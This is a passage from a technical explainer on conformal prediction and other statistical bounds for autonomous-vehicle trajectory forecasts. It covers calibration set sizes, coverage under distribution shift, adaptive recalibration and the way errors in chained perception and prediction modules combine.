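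In general, the coverage is at least ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉/(K + 1), which is never less than 1 − δ. Lindemann and colleagues add that if the errors vary continuously, the coverage is at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1), so it exceeds 1 − δ only slightly. The 1 added to K accounts for the new case. With 100 cases and a δ of 0.01, taking the 99th smallest error would give a coverage of 99/101, or 98 percent, so the formula selects the 100th, which is the largest.

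The argument requires no assumptions about how the module works or how people drive. A module that always predicts constant speed gets the same coverage as the best neural network, but with larger circles. A better forecast therefore gives the planner more room without changing the guarantee.

The radius also doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are. In the example with nine cases, the largest error could be 60 metres instead of 6, and the radius would still be 2.4 metres. The bound limits how often the bus leaves the circle, but not how far outside it goes.

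The statistical bound assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which holds if they are independent samples of the same traffic. Successive forecasts for the same vehicle aren't independent, so a careful calibration would count each encounter as one case.

### From one moment to a whole path

The car has to avoid the bus along its entire path, so it needs a circle for every time step. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which steers a ball-balancing robot around moving obstacles, computes a separate radius for each step. If each circle contains the obstacle with 99 percent probability, the probability that the obstacle leaves at least one of ten circles could be as high as 10 percent. To keep that probability below δ over a path of N steps, the method allows each step a probability of only δ/N, which makes the circles larger.

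An eight-second forecast with ten steps a second has 80 steps. Dividing a total δ of 0.01 equally among them gives 0.000125 per step, which requires at least 7,999 calibration cases. With exactly 7,999 cases, the radius at each step is the largest error recorded at that step. Much of this caution is unnecessary because misses at neighbouring steps tend to happen together.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026) avoids dividing δ by giving each recorded path a single score, its largest scaled error. For positions, such a score is

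S = max over t of ‖y_t − ŷ_t‖/σ_t,

where σ_t is a typical error at step t. The engineers rank the K scores as before to find C, and the circle at step t has the radius Cσ_t. If the score of a new path is at most C, the road user is inside the circle at every step. The whole path therefore has a coverage of 1 − δ, and at a δ of 0.01, 99 recorded paths are enough for a finite radius.

Scaling stops errors in the last second from setting the size of every circle. Suppose the typical error is 0.2 metres after one second and 2 metres after five. If C is 2.5, the circles have radii of 0.5 and 5 metres. Without scaling, the largest error would nearly always come at the end, so the first circle would be almost as large as the last.

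The same method works for several road users at once. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) takes the largest scaled error over a fixed set of objects and times. If the module fails to produce a forecast, the error counts as infinite, so leaving out difficult cases can't shrink the radius. The guarantee doesn't cover the moments between the chosen times. If the times are half a second apart, a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres between them, and the planner needs some other justification for assuming that the car won't swerve in between. *JEPA-Shield* also notes that coverage for a typical path may not hold for a plan chosen from many candidates.

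### How large are the regions?

Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, forecast the trajectories of cars on German motorways five seconds ahead. They divide each error by the spread the network predicts, so the region is larger when the predicted spread is larger. With 685 calibration cases and a δ of 0.05, the 652nd smallest scaled error sets the region's size for a given spread. On test data, the regions for two versions of the network contained the car 95.4 and 95.7 percent of the time, with average interval widths of 2.1 and 2.6 metres.

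These regions are small enough for a planner to use, but the motorway is one of the easiest places to forecast, and the 95 percent applies to each time step separately. At 25 frames a second, a five-second path has 125 frames, and covering them all by dividing δ among them would take 2,499 cases. With 685, the regions would be infinite. The network's predicted uncertainty had a correlation of only about 0.33 with its actual error, so its regions were not reliably larger where the forecast was worse.

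When a vehicle could take quite different routes, such as turning left or going straight on, a single box that contains them all also contains the empty space between them. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) uses a separate region for each kind of movement. With a target coverage of 90 percent, this method and the single box both reached about 90 percent, but on Argoverse 2 the separate regions had a volume about 16 orders of magnitude smaller. The volume is in 24 dimensions, so this is equivalent to a reduction by a factor of nearly five in each dimension.

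### The average and the scene ahead

A coverage of 99 percent is an average over situations. Suppose a robotaxi spends 95 percent of its forecasts on cars that are simply following a lane and 5 percent on cars turning at intersections. If the regions contain the first group 99.9 percent of the time and the second 82 percent, the overall coverage is

0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.82 = 0.99.

The guarantee holds even though almost one in five turning cars leaves its region, so the planner can't use 99 percent as the probability that a particular turning car will stay inside. According to Lindemann and colleagues, no method can guarantee that probability for every individual input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. Methods that scale the region to the scene may bring the coverage of the two groups closer together, but they still guarantee only average coverage.

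A partial solution is to sort situations into types and calibrate each type separately. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, do this for the existing network GameFormer, which forecasts eight seconds ahead. They use nuPlan, a dataset of over 1,300 hours of real driving, and measure errors along the route and across it. To cover the whole path, they estimate how errors at different steps occur together, using a statistical function called a copula, instead of dividing δ among the steps.

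The following figures give the coverage of the whole path and the average area of the region:

| Situation | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1%, 29 m² | 96.9%, 96 m² | 99.0%, 529 m² |
| Roundabout | 84.8%, 41 m² | 92.8%, 118 m² | 96.5%, 390 m² |
| Lane change | 82.7%, 69 m² | 88.3%, 233 m² | 93.7%, 657 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0%, 303 m² | 91.6%, 691 m² | 95.8%, 1,312 m² |

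Coverage is close to the target or above it, except that lane changes fall slightly short at the two stricter levels, which may be chance. The size of the regions is a bigger problem. At 95 percent coverage, the average region at an intersection is as large as a square with sides of 36 metres, which would fill most intersections. The table gives the average area around only one of the network's several forecasts. A path counts as covered if the vehicle stays in the region around any one of them, and there is no way to tell in advance which one that will be, so the planner would have to avoid all the regions.

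Shu and colleagues also estimate how much of each forecast is reliable enough to use. At intersections, this is only the first 1.1 seconds when δ is 0.2, and the first half second when δ is 0.05. A car at 25 mph travels about 12 metres in 1.1 seconds but needs almost 16 to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so a planner that used only this part of the forecast couldn't rely on it for an ordinary stop.

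Separate calibration also depends on the car recognizing which type of situation it is in. The labels need care too, because the category the researchers call "roundabouts" consists of passenger pick-up and drop-off areas. Coverage within each category is still an average, so at intersections it could be much lower for buses than for cars. Engineers can narrow the categories, but each one then needs its own calibration cases.

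### An unlucky calibration set

The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. Lindemann and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated robot that locates two targets with noisy sensors, with δ set to 0.05. They repeated the experiment 500 times, with a new calibration set and test case each time. With calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 cases, the regions were right in 96.3, 94.7 and 95.7 percent of the repetitions, respectively.

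A robotaxi company has one calibration set, because it can't draw a new one for every forecast, and it may use the resulting radius on every car for months. If the 999 cases in that set happen to include unusually few bad forecasts, the radius is too small for the entire fleet.

If the errors have a continuous distribution, the coverage from one calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters K + 1 − m and m, where m is (K + 1)δ rounded down. For 999 cases and a δ of 0.01, the parameters are 990 and 10, which give a mean coverage of 99 percent and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Around 46 percent of calibration sets therefore give a coverage below 99 percent, and about one in 20 gives less than 98.4 percent.

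The remedy is a guarantee with two levels:

P_cal( P(R ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ ) ≥ 1 − β.

Here R is the error of a new case. The inner probability is the coverage for one particular calibration set, and the outer probability is over random draws of that set. The company therefore accepts a risk of at most β that its coverage is below the target. If it drew a new, independent set every month with a β of 0.05, it could expect the radius to be too small in about one month out of 20.

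To get this guarantee, engineers choose a higher rank. Among 999 cases, about ten errors should fall in the worst 1 percent of all errors the module would make. If engineers use the 995th smallest error as the radius, only four errors are larger. The radius is then too small only if the set contains four or fewer of those worst errors, which has a probability of about 3 percent. Using the 994th would raise that probability to about 7 percent, so they need the 995th for a β of 0.05.

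Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare three formulas for this correction and find that the exact calculation needs the fewest cases. The smallest K that gives a finite radius satisfies

(1 − δ)^K ≤ β.

For a δ of 0.01 and a β of 0.05, K is 299. A simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality (a general bound on how far an average can be from its expected value) would require 15,178 cases. At a δ of 0.001, it would require about 1.5 million instead of 2,995. A company that used this formula could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had too little data.

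### PAC bounds and the scenario approach

Researchers also call a two-level guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − β, and "approximately correct" refers to the permitted error rate δ. The scenario approach, from control engineering, gives guarantees of this kind for a different procedure. Engineers sample K cases, find the best setting that satisfies all of them, and calculate how likely that setting is to fail on a new case.

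The scenario approach and the conformal method are equivalent when the only setting is a single radius. The smallest radius that satisfies all K cases is the largest error, so the scenario approach gives the same formula, (1 − δ)^K ≤ β. Engineers may also ignore the few largest errors, and Long and colleagues point out that this reproduces the exact conformal calculation.

They differ when engineers adjust several numbers at once. In *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (2019), Chen, Rosolia and colleagues reduced over 140,000 three-second recordings from US-101, a Californian highway, to 17 typical manoeuvres. Their network scores each manoeuvre in every new scene, and the planner has to allow for every one whose score reaches its threshold. They set the 17 thresholds on separate data, just low enough to include every manoeuvre that occurred.

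The reported bound, computed from 63,786 cases, is that the module misses the true manoeuvre at most 0.039 percent of the time, with 99 percent confidence. On other data from the highway, it missed 0.016 percent of the time. For 17 thresholds, the theorem seems to give a bound of about 0.048 percent instead, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion. A single threshold would give about 0.007 percent with the same amount of data, so the additional thresholds loosen the bound considerably. The theorem also requires independent cases, which is doubtful for neighbouring cars in the same traffic.

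Chen and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the same problem with 23,919 calibration cases. The miss rate on test data was slightly above the target at all seven levels they tested, for example 0.127 percent instead of 0.1 percent and 0.06 percent instead of 0.04 percent. The seven results are not independent because they share a calibration set, and one slightly unlucky set would produce differences of about this size. Some manoeuvres were too rare to provide much calibration data.

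*TrajPAC*, the 2023 tool that tests whether pedestrian forecasts are stable, is an early PAC method for prediction modules. It adds small random shifts to the recorded positions in one scene, runs the module on each altered version, and fits a linear formula for the forecast's distance from the true path. Zhang and colleagues prove that the formula's margin of error holds for all but a share ε of the possible shifts, with confidence 1 − η, if the number of runs is at least

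K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1).

T is the number of past positions for each person, and N is the number of people nearby. The experiments use eight past positions and set both ε and η to 0.01, so a pedestrian with five others nearby requires about 20,300 runs. In one scene, with shifts of up to 3 centimetres, the bound on the average error of the best of 20 forecasts was 0.98 metres for one network and 1.76 metres for another.

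The cases in *TrajPAC* are artificial, so engineers can produce as many as they have computing time for. In principle they could set ε to 10⁻⁹, which would take about 200 billion runs. The desktop computer in the study ran one network 52 times a second, and at that rate the runs would take more than a century, though a large data centre would be much faster. But the probability applies to random shifts around one recorded scene, not to new traffic.

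### A billion cases

A prediction module that faces ten critical situations an hour can fail in only about one in a billion of them if it is to stay within 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A whole-path δ of 0.01 is stricter than any level in the nuPlan results, but if one forecast counts for each critical situation, the road user would still leave the region about once in ten hours. That is ten million times the hourly limit, so the guarantee would be sufficient only if at most one in ten million of these misses led to a serious crash. Chen and colleagues also consider their much lower miss rate too high for real self-driving cars, though they note that an unexpected manoeuvre doesn't necessarily lead to an accident and that the connection needs more research.

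The obvious response is to choose a smaller δ. The rank ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ can't be larger than K, or there is no error with that rank and the radius is infinite. A finite radius therefore requires

K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

The table gives the smallest number of independent cases for both kinds of guarantee, with a β of 0.05 for the second.

| δ | Average guarantee | Two-level guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
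| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 1 billion | about 3 billion |

The figure of three billion is ln(20)/δ, the same formula that gives the number of failure-free hours needed in road testing. Both methods need a similar amount of data because they rely on waiting for a rare event to occur and make no assumption about how errors behave.

Calibration can reuse old recordings after every update, unlike a count of crashes. If Waymo had kept usable recordings of all its 270 million driverless miles and met ten independent critical situations an hour, it would have about 110 million cases. The smallest δ with a finite radius would be around 9 × 10⁻⁹, within a factor of ten of the target.

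But that radius would be the largest error in 11 million hours of driving. It might come from a driver who made a U-turn across four lanes, or from a tracking fault that put a car on the wrong side of the street. Every forecast for every road user would get a region large enough to include that error. Even with enough data for a finite bound, these regions would leave the car no free space to drive in.

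### Extrapolating to rarer errors

Engineers could try to avoid the billion cases by fitting a curve to the errors they have and extending it. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record, provides a suitable curve. For many distributions, the errors above a high threshold u approximately follow

P(R > u + x, given R > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ).

Here s sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is close to zero, the probability of a large error falls exponentially with its size. If ξ is positive, the probability follows a power law and falls much more slowly, and if ξ is negative, errors have a maximum size.

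The shape of the tail has a large effect on the radius when δ is 10⁻⁹. Suppose that 1 percent of a module's errors are larger than 3 metres and 0.1 percent are larger than 4.5 metres. If the tail is exponential, each further factor of ten adds 1.5 metres, and the radius for a δ of 10⁻⁹ is 3 + 7 × 1.5 = 13.5 metres. If the tail follows a power law, each factor of ten multiplies the error by 1.5, and the radius is 3 × 1.5⁷ ≈ 51 metres. At a δ of 10⁻⁴, the two curves are only 75 centimetres apart, so it would take very many cases to tell which is right. Results from nuPlan suggest that the tails can be heavy, since the region for normal driving grew more than fivefold when δ fell from 0.1 to 0.05.

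More data could establish the curve's shape within the range engineers have observed, but extrapolating beyond that range also assumes that the rarest errors have the same causes as the unusual ones. Most large errors may come from drivers who brake or accelerate harder than expected. The pickup towed backwards in Phoenix was a different kind of event, and a curve fitted to a million cases of hard braking would contain no information about it.

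Distributionally robust optimization makes its assumption in another form. Long and colleagues describe a version that takes the ordinary 1 − δ point of the calibration errors and adds a margin r in metres, which makes the bound finite for any number of cases. The margin is

r = (1/m) √(ln(2/β)/(2K)).

This requires that all errors lie in a known range and that their probability density is at least m everywhere in it. Large errors are rare, so m has to be small. Suppose the range is 0 to 10 metres and m is 0.001 per metre. With 999 cases and a β of 0.05, the margin is 43 metres, over four times the largest possible error. Long and colleagues acknowledge that engineers usually don't know m and tune the margin by trial and error instead, so the guarantee no longer holds. They recommend conformal prediction as the default.

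At such small values of δ, a statistical region may be no smaller than a reachable set. For the bus at 5 m/s, the reachable set was 37 metres long after three seconds, while circles with radii of 13.5 and 51 metres are 27 and 102 metres across. A planner would do better to use the reachable set than the larger circle, even though road users on the drives near Munich appeared to break the set's assumptions far more often than once in a billion cases.

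## When do statistical bounds stop holding?

Conformal prediction guarantees its coverage only if the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable. A robotaxi company calibrates on past drives, then uses the radius on later drives, which may involve different weather, different streets and newer software. Coverage can then fall even if the prediction module is unchanged. The size of the drop depends on what changed, and a bend in the road can reduce coverage more than a move to another continent.

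### From Boston to Singapore

Long and colleagues tested this on nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore. Their predictor assumes that every vehicle keeps its current speed and heading, and is not learned from data. Its forecasts for six seconds ahead had a median error of 9.4 metres across 49,787 recorded paths. With a δ of 0.1 and 1,000 random paths for calibration, the radius averaged 24 metres, and the circles contained 90.1 percent of the other vehicles. In their example of a turning car, the radius grows from about 1 metre after half a second to about 27 metres after six seconds. They calibrated each time step separately, so the guarantee does not cover the path as a whole.

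Circles this large would cover most intersections, but such a simple predictor makes it easy to see which changes matter. Moving from Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps left, made almost no difference. The 90th-percentile error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. Calibrating on vehicles driving straight and testing on turning vehicles raised the 90th-percentile error from 20.2 to 29.7 metres, and the circles contained only 66.9 percent of the turning vehicles.

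The predictor forecasts a straight path, without using a map or accounting for which side of the road people drive on. Its error is the distance between the vehicle's forecast and actual positions. If a car takes a right-angled bend with a radius of 15 metres at a steady 5 m/s, it ends up 26 metres from its forecast position after six seconds. In Singapore, where people drive on the left, the same turn is a mirror image and produces the same error. The city would affect the error only if people there turned, braked or accelerated more often or more sharply.

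### Learned models in a new city

A neural network learns where lanes run and how local drivers behave from its training recordings, so its errors can depend on the city. Much of the evidence concerns learned planners, which choose the car's own path but often learn from the same kind of recordings as forecasters. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained one such planner, SparseDrive, only on recordings from Boston. Its average error rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, and its collision rate rose from 0.01 percent to between 0.10 and 0.51 percent.

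Some of the increase may be due to those streets being harder. *RoCA* (2025) helps to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity in scenes where the car had to turn. A version of SparseDrive trained on Boston recordings had an average error of 1.06 metres in Singapore, which fell to 0.79 metres after further training on Singapore recordings. Unfamiliarity therefore explains at least a quarter of the error in these scenes.

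A bound may well stop holding in a city where traffic drives on the other side of the road. In one simulated example from *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), vehicles trained in Singapore kept left in Boston, and two of them met head-on within four seconds. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) found that additional training on some American cities carried over almost fully to another American city, but only partly to Singapore.

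*TerraZero* (2026) reports a counterexample, a driving policy that learned by trial and error in simulation instead of by imitating people. Trained only on American maps, it scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. It had apparently learned to follow the lane's direction. Most forecasters learn by imitating recorded traffic, so they are probably more like the planners that struggled, but engineers would have to measure this for each module.

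Bad weather affects the forecast through perception. Long and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on clean photographs for a target coverage of 90 percent, then added noise to the test images. Coverage fell to 87 percent at the mildest of five noise levels and 50 percent at the strongest. Fog and motion blur also pushed it below the target. A new type of vehicle, such as a delivery robot, is a more extreme case, because the calibration data contains no forecast errors for it.

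### Many forecasts from one drive

nuScenes consists of about 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, so the 49,787 paths include dozens from the same few moments of traffic. Splitting them at random puts paths from one scene into both the calibration and the test data. The 90.1 percent therefore confirms that the method works on shuffled recordings, which is weaker than showing that a radius holds on next month's drives.

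Related cases also make a calibration set seem larger than it is. If n forecasts come in groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation of r, they estimate an average about as precisely as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent forecasts would. Suppose a company follows 100 vehicles for 30 seconds each and records ten forecasts a second. It has 30,000 forecasts, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only about 200. At a δ of 0.1, the standard deviation of the measured miss rate is then about 2 percentage points instead of 0.2.

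Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, avoid the problem by scoring each simulated run only once, by its largest scaled error, so that only the runs have to be exchangeable. But 1,000 calibration cases then require 1,000 separate runs.

### When the mix changes

The 24-metre radius calculated from all the nuScenes paths is too small for turning vehicles, which would need 29.7 metres. By the figures above, it must contain between 67 and 90 percent of turning vehicles. It contains a larger share of vehicles driving straight, which raises the average.

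Such an average can fall even if nobody drives differently. In the earlier example, coverage was 99.9 percent for cars following a lane and 82 percent for turning cars, which averaged 99 percent when 5 percent of cars were turning. If the robotaxi moves to a district where 20 percent of cars are turning, the average falls to 96.3 percent and misses become nearly four times as common.

### Drivers who react to the car

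A new planner changes the traffic around it. If a robotaxi starts leaving more room around other cars, their drivers may cut in front of it more often than they did when the calibration data was collected. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift because the system itself causes it.

Their remedy is a loop. Engineers record traffic around the current planner, calculate a new radius, let the planner use it, and record again until the radius stops changing. Binny and Dixit prove that the loop settles if

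L_planner × L_calibration < 1.

L_planner limits how much the traffic changes for each metre added to the radius, and L_calibration limits how much the radius changes in response to the traffic. In an invented example, a planner with no margin needs a radius of 2 metres, and each metre of margin in use adds half a metre to the radius needed. The successive radii are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 metres, and they approach 4. If each metre added 1.2 metres instead, the radii would be 2, 4.4, 7.3 and 10.7 metres, and they would keep growing without limit.

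In simulations with two or three agents, the loop raised success rates by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods. The proof requires small changes in the radius to have small effects, which may not be true in real traffic. A slightly longer gap can be enough to make a driver pull into it. The radius can also jump after a small change in the errors. If 90.1 percent of errors are 1 metre and the rest are 20 metres, the radius for a δ of 0.1 is about 1 metre. If another 0.2 percent of errors grow to 20 metres, the radius becomes 20 metres. Until the loop settles, the cars drive with a radius that was right for the traffic around the previous planner.

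An attacker who alters the module's inputs can search for the cases in which the forecast is worst, so the share of ordinary cases with large errors is a poor guide to how often the attacker will succeed. If the module has a stability guarantee, engineers can add the largest change in the forecast that the guarantee allows to the bound's radius, but this protects only against alterations of the size the guarantee covers.

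### Giving some cases more weight

If only the mix of situations has changed, engineers can correct for it by reweighting. Each calibration case x gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the ratio of how likely such a case is in the new conditions to how likely it was in the old ones. The radius is then the smallest C for which the cases with errors up to C hold a share of at least 1 − δ of the total weight, counting the weight of the new case as if its error were infinite.

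In the district where the share of turning cars rises from 5 to 20 percent, turning cars get a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and the others get 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. This weighting reduces precision, because 50 turning cars among 1,000 cases now determine much of the result. The 1,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 680 equally weighted ones, according to a common approximation that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

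Engineers need recordings from the new district to estimate the weights, but they don't need to know how accurate the forecasts were there. The method assumes that people in the same situation behave as they did in the calibration data. If drivers in the new district also turn more sharply, the weights don't correct for it. Reweighting also couldn't have corrected for the shift from straight driving to turning on nuScenes, because the calibration set contained no turns to weight more heavily.

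### Widening for a stated shift

Engineers can instead state how large a shift they want to withstand and enlarge the radius to match. Long and colleagues use two numbers. All but a share ρ of the errors may grow by at most η metres, and the remaining share may change in any way. Apart from a small correction for the size of the calibration set, the new radius is

C = (the 1 − δ + ρ point of the calibration errors) + η.

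They applied this to the turning vehicles, still with calibration data from straight driving only:

| Stated shift | Guarantee | Average radius | Coverage of turning vehicles | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average | 20.3 m | 66.9% | 0% |
| η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | Average | 30.2 m | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| η = 8 m | Two-level | 31.1 m | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | Two-level | 36.7 m | 96.9% | 100% |

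Restoring the coverage therefore added 10 to 16 metres to the radius. The 90th-percentile errors of the two groups differ by 9.5 metres, so the true shift was larger than the stated 8 metres and the theorem did not apply in that case. The radius was still large enough because the separate correction for an unlucky calibration set happened to add 2.8 metres.

Someone has to choose η and ρ before seeing the new conditions. Long and colleagues acknowledge that all of these methods need the size of the shift as an input, and that estimating it from data is still an open problem. For the altered photographs, they chose a budget to suit the mildest level of alteration. The stricter conformal version kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels but not at the stronger ones.

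The radius is infinite if ρ, the share of cases that are of an entirely new kind, is as large as δ. With a δ of 0.01, a company can allow for almost 1 percent of cases being new in this way, but with a δ of 10⁻⁹ it would have to be sure that fewer than one in a billion are.

Rahaman and colleagues widen the radius less by using a quantity the car can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce typical forecast errors for each value of that quantity. On the road, the car measures the current value, generates matching calibration errors, and widens the radius only to allow for the generator's inaccuracy.

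The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other agents, whose average sideways speed was the observed quantity. In ten environments increasingly different from the original, two versions with widening kept coverage at the 90 percent target and almost always avoided collisions. A planner that chose its whole path at the start and used the original radius collided often, and using generated errors without widening also led to some collisions. Updating the plan along the way prevented many collisions even where coverage was too low, which suggests that frequent new forecasts make up for some bad prediction regions.

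The test environments were close to those in the generator's training data. For a condition without data, the method relies on the most similar known conditions, which is reasonable for medium-density traffic but not for a first encounter with snow. With 500 to 1,000 generated samples, each planning step took up to half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but their simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second.

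### Correcting the radius after misses

Adaptive methods need no estimate of the shift, because they respond to misses as they occur. After each forecast, the car updates the miss rate δ_t that it uses to calculate the radius:

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − m_t).

Here m_t is 1 if the road user left the region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the correction. A miss lowers δ_t, which enlarges the next region, and each success lets the region shrink a little.

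Adding up the updates over T forecasts shows that the number of misses is δT + (δ₁ − δ_(T+1))/γ. Once δ_t drops to zero the region is infinite and further misses are impossible, so δ_t can never fall below −γ. The number of misses is therefore at most

δT + δ₁/γ + 1,

whatever the traffic does. With δ and δ₁ at 0.01 and γ at 0.0001, that allows 101 misses more than the target rate would. As T grows, these hardly affect the average, but all 101 may come in the first minutes of a snowstorm, and a single one can be enough for a crash.

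A larger γ speeds up the correction. At γ = 0.005 the bound allows only three extra misses, but with 999 calibration cases, two misses in a row make the region infinite. The planner then cannot find a path that avoids the region until 18 more forecasts, almost two seconds' worth, have raised δ_t enough to make it finite again. A method could also reach a long-run miss rate of 1 percent by repeatedly drawing 99 infinite regions and then an empty one. Rahaman and colleagues likewise object that an average over time does not ensure safety at any particular moment.

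The bound also assumes that each forecast can be checked immediately. A forecast six seconds ahead can only be checked six seconds later, and the module runs another 60 rounds with the old radius in the meantime. By then the encounter with the bus is usually over, so any correction to the radius comes too late to affect it.

### Checking the assumptions while driving

Another approach is to monitor the assumptions that the guarantee depends on. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al.) proposes this for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Engineers list every assumption behind the safety proof, such as the assumption that the measured distance to an obstacle is accurate to within a set error. Each assumption has a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, and a logical formula combines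 the estimates.

The formula matters because not every broken assumption is dangerous. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the detector's tendency to overlook obstacles makes no difference at that moment. But the printed formula reverses the checks, testing for overlooked obstacles when the vehicle has detected one and for false alarms when it hasn't, so the monitors need checking as well. The position paper sets out a plan but does not measure how often the monitors would miss a broken assumption.

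One type of monitor for a prediction module detects unfamiliar inputs. It measures how much the current scene differs from the calibration scenes and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the false alarm rate reliably because they have plenty of ordinary scenes. But with ten checks a second, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce 360 false alarms an hour, so engineers would need a much higher threshold, which would make the monitor miss more unfamiliar scenes.

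The rate of missed alarms is harder to establish because it depends on conditions that nobody has recorded. Engineers can test the detector on conditions they think of, such as fog or a parade. If it recognizes all 20 they try, it could still miss up to 14 percent of such conditions, at 95 percent confidence, and this bound assumes that the 20 were a random sample of the conditions cars will meet. Judging by Chugh and Dorn's motorway tests, the network's own uncertainty isn't a dependable alarm either. Some shifts don't show in the inputs at all. For example, a car about to turn can look just like one that will go straight on.

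The car can detect those by counting misses. If the true miss rate has risen from δ to p, a standard sequential test with a false alarm probability of a needs about

ln(1/a) / [p ln(p/δ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − δ))]

independent encounters to notice. For the turning vehicles on nuScenes, δ was 0.1 and p was 0.331, so with a at 0.001 about 35 encounters would be enough. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 takes about 490. A rise from one in a billion to one in 100 million takes about 490 million, or 49 million hours at ten encounters an hour. Counting misses can therefore reveal that a region has become much too small for ordinary traffic, but not that a very low failure rate has become ten times higher.

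### Which failures can a company bound in advance?

A company can prepare for a change whose size it knows. It can reweight its calibration data for a different mix of familiar situations and widen the prediction regions to cover input errors up to a stated size. Before opening in a new city, it can drive there with a human at the wheel and calibrate again. At ten encounters an hour, collecting the 299 independent encounters that a two-level guarantee needs at a δ of 0.01 would take about 30 hours. The new radius then holds for that city as long as the traffic, weather and planner stay as they were during those hours, so a calibration done in July does not cover driving in snow.

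Nobody can estimate from recordings how likely an unrecorded situation is, or how drivers will respond to a planner that has not yet been on the road. Worst-case reachable sets still cover such cases if road users keep to the assumed limits, but a statistical region may not, and the company finds out only when road users first move outside it. The company can then at least send one car's forecast errors to the rest of the fleet. In Phoenix, a second Waymo car hit the same towed pickup several minutes after the first, and a monitor that reported the first car's wrong forecast might have prevented the second collision.

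## How does a bounded module work with monitors, fallbacks and redundancy?

Engineers often calibrate a prediction module on its own, but in the car it depends on perception and affects the driving only through a planner. Perception errors can invalidate the module's bound, and the planner can use the bound poorly. Many designs therefore add a monitor that can reject a dangerous plan and a fallback that takes over. With a good monitor, the car can tolerate a thousand times as many module failures, but only if the module and monitor rarely fail on the same scenes.

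### Calibrated parts, uncalibrated chain

Suppose a module's errors three seconds ahead stay within 2.4 metres in 99 percent of calibration cases, all taken from recordings corrected to give every bus its true speed. On the road, the module has to use the speed that perception measures. If that speed is off by 0.5 m/s, a constant-speed forecast shifts by 1.5 metres. The bus will then fall outside the 2.4-metre bound more than 1 percent of the time, even though the module hasn't changed.

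Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, measured this effect on a system that compares photographs of rooms. One network estimates the distance to each point in a photograph, and a second uses two of these depth maps to estimate how much the views overlap. They calibrated the second network on true depth maps, aiming for intervals that contain the true overlap 90 percent of the time, then gave it the first network's estimates. The intervals then contained the true overlap only 27.5 percent of the time with one conformal method and 19.6 percent with another, although both methods are meant to handle changing data. When they calibrated the two networks together as a single black box, the figure was 90.9 percent.

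Correcting for unfamiliar inputs isn't enough, because even a perfect second network would calculate the overlap correctly but from the wrong depth maps. Joint calibration works by widening the intervals, here from an average width of 0.33 to 1.14. An overlap lies between 0 and 1, so intervals this wide exclude very little. The narrow intervals would have made the system seem far more accurate than it was.

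A company that buys perception and prediction from different suppliers may have no recordings that have passed through both. For this case, Gong and colleagues bound the combined error S by

S ≤ U + W.

U would be how far a forecast moves when the module gets perceived positions instead of true ones, and W would be the forecast's error with true positions. Engineers can measure U and W on separate data. They split the permitted miscoverage δ into δ₁ and δ₂, then add the value that U exceeds with probability δ₁ to the value that W exceeds with probability δ₂. If those values are 1.5 and 2.4 metres, the radius is 3.9 metres. On the room photographs, the sum was too cautious, with coverage of 99.6 percent and an average width of 1.50. Calculating the sum separately for groups of similar cases lowered coverage to 90.8 percent and the average width to 1.22.

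A robotaxi company has an easier option, since it can calibrate prediction on the output of its own perception system. It then has to recalibrate after every perception update, even if the prediction module stays the same. It also has to count the people its perception system missed, because they get no forecasts and so are left out of the forecast error.

### What the planner does with the uncertainty

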